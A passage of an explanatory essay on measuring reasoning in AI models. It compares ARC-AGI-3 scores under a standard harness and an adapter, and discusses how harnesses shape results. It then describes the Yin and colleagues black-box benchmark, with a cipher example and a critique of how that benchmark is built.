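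By December, when ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 competition, several companies had scores under both conditions. The Standard scores below, apart from GPT-6 Astra's, come from Faisal, and the higher ones from ARC Prize:

| Model | Standard harness | Higher published score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
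| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the Standard harness but trails it by 2 with the adapter, so which model appears to reason better in unfamiliar games depends on the setup. The Standard harness measures how well the models cope with little support, and the adapter measures what customers can get from them. The adapter scores are so close to the maximum that they hardly separate the models any more.

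A bare harness favours models trained to work under similar conditions. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning, so a harness that discards it tests them under conditions that were rare in their training. A harness can also supply part of the solution. Zeng and colleagues built one that makes the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. With this harness, an unmodified GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games.

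That number is somewhat inflated, because the system replayed every game on which it had scored below 80, using a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result. Even so, the gap between 38% and 95% suggests that GPT-5.6 could carry out most of the steps but did not organise them well on its own. Whether that counts as a lack of reasoning depends on whether reasoning includes choosing a method. For most work it does, since someone who has to supply the scientific method along with the task has already done some of the thinking.

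Under Chollet's distinction, a setting that preserves what the model has worked out leaves the reasoning to the model, while an instruction to form and test hypotheses is closer to a hint, at least when it was written for the games in the test. The boundary is not sharp, because a developer could train the same habit into the next model. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra already turned unfamiliar games into logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them, and that it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

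ARC Prize does not think the 100% result settles the question. According to Faisal, it is working on ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, with tasks that require a genuinely new idea.

### Tests that combine the kinds of reasoning

In ARC-AGI-3, a player has to find rules, work out their consequences and plan in one game. Other researchers mix the kinds of reasoning in a simpler setting, the black box, where the solver can choose inputs and see outputs but never sees the rule that connects them. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 96 black boxes, divided among computer programs, logic circuits, moving objects, ciphers, puzzles and game opponents.

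Suppose the box contains a cipher that moves each letter forward in the alphabet by its position in the word. A model that enters "a", "b" and "c" gets back "b", "c" and "d", and will probably conclude that every letter moves forward by one. That rule fits all three results but is wrong for any word of two letters or more. If the model enters "aaaa" instead, it gets "bcde", which makes the real rule obvious. After 10 or 20 turns, the model has to encode new words, such as "dog", which becomes "eqj".

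Yin and colleagues take their framework from the philosopher Charles Peirce, who described discovery as a cycle. The solver guesses a rule (abduction), works out what it implies for a new case (deduction) and revises it based on the result (induction). Peirce uses "induction" to mean testing rules, whereas psychologists use it to mean finding them. The cycle has no separate stage for planning, which Yin and colleagues include under deduction.

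The researchers tested 19 models. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, came first in five of the six groups when given 10 turns and in four when given 20. It scored above 70% on most of the easy boxes and about 40% on most of the hard ones. The researchers concluded that all the models lacked the high-level planning to explore efficiently and adapt to what they found. This may no longer be true of the newest models, since GPT-6 Astra needed few actions in ARC-AGI-3.

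This format is closer to science or debugging than a number series is, because the solver decides what evidence to collect. But it is hard to tell from a single score what went wrong. Suppose a correct answer requires three steps to succeed: choosing useful inputs, finding the rule and applying it. A model with an 80% chance of success at each step gets about 51% of the answers right. So does a model with a 95% chance at each of the first two steps and a 57% chance at the last, although it usually finds the rule and makes most of its mistakes when applying it.

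Wrong answers sometimes show whether a model failed to find the rule or failed to apply it. A model that encodes "dog" as "eph" has moved every letter by one, so it has the wrong rule, while "eqk" looks like a slip in applying the right one. Researchers could also give every model the same list of inputs and outputs, so that it doesn't have to choose experiments, and then state the rule, so that it only has to apply it. The difference between the scores would show roughly where each model loses marks. This brings back narrow tests, with the advantage that they all concern the same problem.

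Another weakness, which this would not fix, is that some of the boxes contain standard textbook programs. Yin and colleagues avoided familiar games because models might already know the strategies, but their easy programs include bubble sort and the Fibonacci numbers, and their hard ones include heapsort and the sieve of Eratosthenes, a way of finding primes. A model that enters 7, 3, 5 and is shown neighbouring numbers swapping places may recognise bubble sort rather than work it out, whereas a biologist with an unexplained result has no list of known answers to pick from.
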